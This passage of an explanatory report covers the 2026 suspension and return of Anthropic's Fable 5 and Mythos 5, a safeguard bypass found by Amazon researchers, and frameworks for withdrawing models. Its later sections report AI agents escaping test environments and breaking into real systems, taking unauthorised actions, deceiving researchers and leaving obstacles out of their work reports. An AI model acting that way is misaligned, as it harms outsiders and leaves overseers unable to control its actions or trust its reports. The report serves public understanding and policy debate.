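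Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for competitors.

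Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised. It kept the restriction but made it visible, so that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as those about hacking and biology did.

Its developer team explained the original choice in a statement that Willison quoted. When people can see a safeguard trigger, they can reword a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. That is an advantage, but it depends on users not knowing when the safeguard has triggered, and this affects everyone who relies on the answers. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable could not tell whether the model had failed, the question was hard or a safeguard had weakened the reply. Anyone comparing models on AI engineering tasks would have had the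 same problem.

The policy also undercut Anthropic's assurance seven weeks before, in its post-mortem on Claude Code, that it never intentionally degrades its models. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether.

### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

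The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department's directive, and the firm described it as the first known use of export controls in this way.

The government gave little public explanation. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and officials provided only verbal evidence. The company learned that officials were reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials had already been worried about such models since Anthropic warned that Mythos could find flaws that hackers might use against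 critical networks.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all releases of new frontier models. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

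When Anthropic tested the findings in the report, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Only one finding went further than identifying a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried matched Fable 5 on it, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but they address the right question, which is how much the bypass gave an attacker beyond what other tools already offered.

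The rule for holding an update that a company thinks may be bad helps explain the government's caution. If officials thought a serious breach would do 100 times as much harm as a needless suspension, they should have suspended the model even if they put the chance of a breach at 1%. The rule also requires them to revise that estimate as evidence comes in. Anthropic wrote that it spent two weeks reviewing the report with officials. Comparing the model with older ones would have taken far less time if both sides had agreed beforehand on what result would count as dangerous.

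Critics also blamed Anthropic for the government's reaction. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". The Next Web noted that Anthropic had called for AI laboratories to slow down together on 5 June, and that Amodei had complained that policy was moving very slowly on 10 June, two days before the government acted.

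OpenAI faced a milder version of the same process when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request. It said such limits should not become the long-term default. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework that let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the government had not finished developing it.

### The return of Fable 5

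Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that defend networks and run infrastructure. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and developer platform the next day, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow as soon as possible. The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, more than six times as long as the model had been available before its withdrawal.

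Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic had already designed Fable 5 to make this kind of error. Its classifiers have what the company calls a safety margin, which means they also block requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may then get answers only to those requests. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

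Because attacks are rare, widening such a margin quickly increases the number of harmless requests blocked for each extra attack stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest stops 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. With a wider margin, a classifier that catches 99% and wrongly flags 4% stops 40 more harmful requests and about 30,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 750 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That may be worthwhile if a single attack could shut down a power grid.

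Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 makes each mistaken flag less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Before the suspension, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did not give a figure for the new classifier, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the restored product was for programmers.

The company also proposed a common way to rate bypasses, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

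- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. A shared scale would let governments and companies debate how a bypass scores rather than whether one exists, since one nearly always does. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models or the computing power they run on, so a regulator would have reason to set its own thresholds.

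### Stopping a model before release

Companies have also stopped models that no customer had used. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing an internal model built for long tasks and later returning it to limited use. Staff are a sensible first group for an ordinary update, but they may be one of the riskiest for a model that acts on its own, because they can connect it to the company's code, servers and passwords.

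Testing carries a similar risk. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that during the summer, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had intentionally run the models in its incidents without their usual cyber safeguards, as part of a test. A company has to turn off a model's safeguards to measure its full danger, but a badly configured test can then harm outsiders.

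The British government's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs, or about 8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. The institute noted that some tasks were very hard or impossible as configured, which may have led agents to look for other routes. The figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, although people do give agents impossible tasks there too.

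This kind of behaviour led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, shortly before its planned October release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar report in The New York Times. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

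After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of it keeping that promise. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which tended to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's quoted statements include no scores for GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on it or whether the company accepted a smaller version of the same fault.

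Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. This removes one way for a model to do harm during training, but the company still has to find out how the model behaves online before customers connect it to the web.

On 30 November Amodei described three separate delays at Anthropic, which some headlines, including CyberScoop's, ran together:

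| What Anthropic delayed | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Staff were still testing it and strengthening monitoring | Not stated |
| Early training of its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

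Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay and reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one, which makes research use a separate stage with its own soak period. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He also wants a law that would require companies to assess a model's risks before using it internally and let regulators block that use.

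Internal stages are hard for outsiders to check, because no customer notices when a company skips one. Anthropic has let evaluators from organisations such as METR and SecureBio work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Whether this amounts to independent oversight will depend on what the evaluators may publish and whether the company can end their access.

### Testing the deployment-corrections framework

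Three years before the Fable 5 suspension, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had listed the tools a company could use if a released model proved dangerous. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort them into five classes, which range from blocking individual users to shutting the model down. They intended companies to combine these tools and to choose the mildest combination that would contain the threat. The cases of 2026 show how well each class worked:

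| Tool | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can use the model | Mythos 5's return to approved US organisations | Worked for customers the company already knew |
| Limit how often people can use it | None for safety reasons | Would slow bulk misuse such as spam, but one attack may need few requests |
| Restrict what it can do | Fable 5's new classifier | Let the model return, but blocked more harmless work |
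| Restrict what people may use it for | Mythos 5 for defensive work only | Relies on checking what customers do |
| Shut it down | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June | Fast, but affected everyone |

The government had asked for the first of these, a restriction on certain users, but Anthropic had to use the last because it did not collect the information that the restriction required. Even the Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had chosen individually, lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic may have known the organisations but not the nationality of every employee who used the model. A company that expects such orders could verify some users in advance and keep serving them, but it would then have to hold identity documents for many people.

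O'Brien and colleagues also warn that restricting a model to approved users can fail if attackers hack into those users' accounts. In one of their scenarios, a company considers keeping a dangerous model available to trusted customers but shuts it down completely because of this risk. OpenAI seems to have had the same concern about GPT-6 Cyber, for which it added identity and account security requirements.

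The framework divides the response to an incident into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Anthropic had prepared well in one respect, since Opus 4.8 was already handling the requests that Fable 5 refused and could take over the rest. Monitoring depended partly on outsiders, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass. Execution was quick. Recovery took 19 days and followed the framework's advice to repair the model and have others test the repair.

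On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending gained access to an Australian government statistics site and then to three more government systems. Australian officials complained that OpenAI took almost three months to report the incident, according to UA.News.

The framework assumes that the developer decides when to act, and suggests regulation mainly to overcome the developer's reluctance. In the Fable 5 case, the government decided, and the developer disagreed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies set the triggers for a shutdown in advance, and the case suggests that governments also need to set triggers in advance.

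They expected companies to hesitate to withdraw a model because customers would depend on it and competitors would gain. Their examples of quick shutdowns were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days. Fable 5 also lasted three days, so few businesses could have built much on it. None of the 2026 cases involved withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year, which would be a much harder test.

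The financial risk looks less certain. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the 30 November announcement. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

The framework also covers only models already deployed. The summer's break-ins happened during tests and training, before there were customers to protect or accounts to block. The same tools can apply earlier if companies treat staff, evaluators and automated test runs as users. For example, OpenAI removed internet access during training, which fits the corrections O'Brien and colleagues list because they include limits on tools such as web browsing.

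### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Every tool in the framework depends on the company controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, and say the restrictions are largely unenforceable for them.

A downloaded copy of a model's weights runs on the user's own computers. The developer can remove the weights from its website, but people can still use and share the copies they already have. It can change the licence, but people who plan to commit crimes will ignore it. It also doesn't receive the requests people send to their copies, so it can't monitor them and may never learn how much harm the copies cause.

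The safeguards are easy to remove as well. A classifier is a separate program, and a person who runs the weights can leave it out. Safety training changes the weights themselves, but users can train the model further until it stops refusing. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June could have stopped new downloads from its site, but not the use of existing copies. In the earlier formula for expected harm, a company that hosts a model can reduce the time for which people are exposed, but that time has no limit once the weights are published.

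The developer can publish a repaired version, but users decide whether to install it, and anyone who wants the faulty behavior will keep the old version.

Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only on its own servers in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, before their planned release. A leak or theft turns a restricted model into an open one, so access tiers depend on keeping the weights secure. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make theft harder.

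The same permanence is useful to honest users. Nobody can change an open model's personality overnight, block foreigners from using it, or withdraw it from a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment. People who lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening because of their own or someone else's citizenship might reasonably prefer a weaker model that they could keep.

A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to do all its checking beforehand. It can release smaller models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, though a larger one may have dangerous abilities that the smaller ones lack. A safer course is to host the model first, watch how people misuse it and publish the weights only once equally capable models are available to everyone. The developer would still have to judge how dangerous the model might become after release, because people can make it more capable with tools or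 further training.
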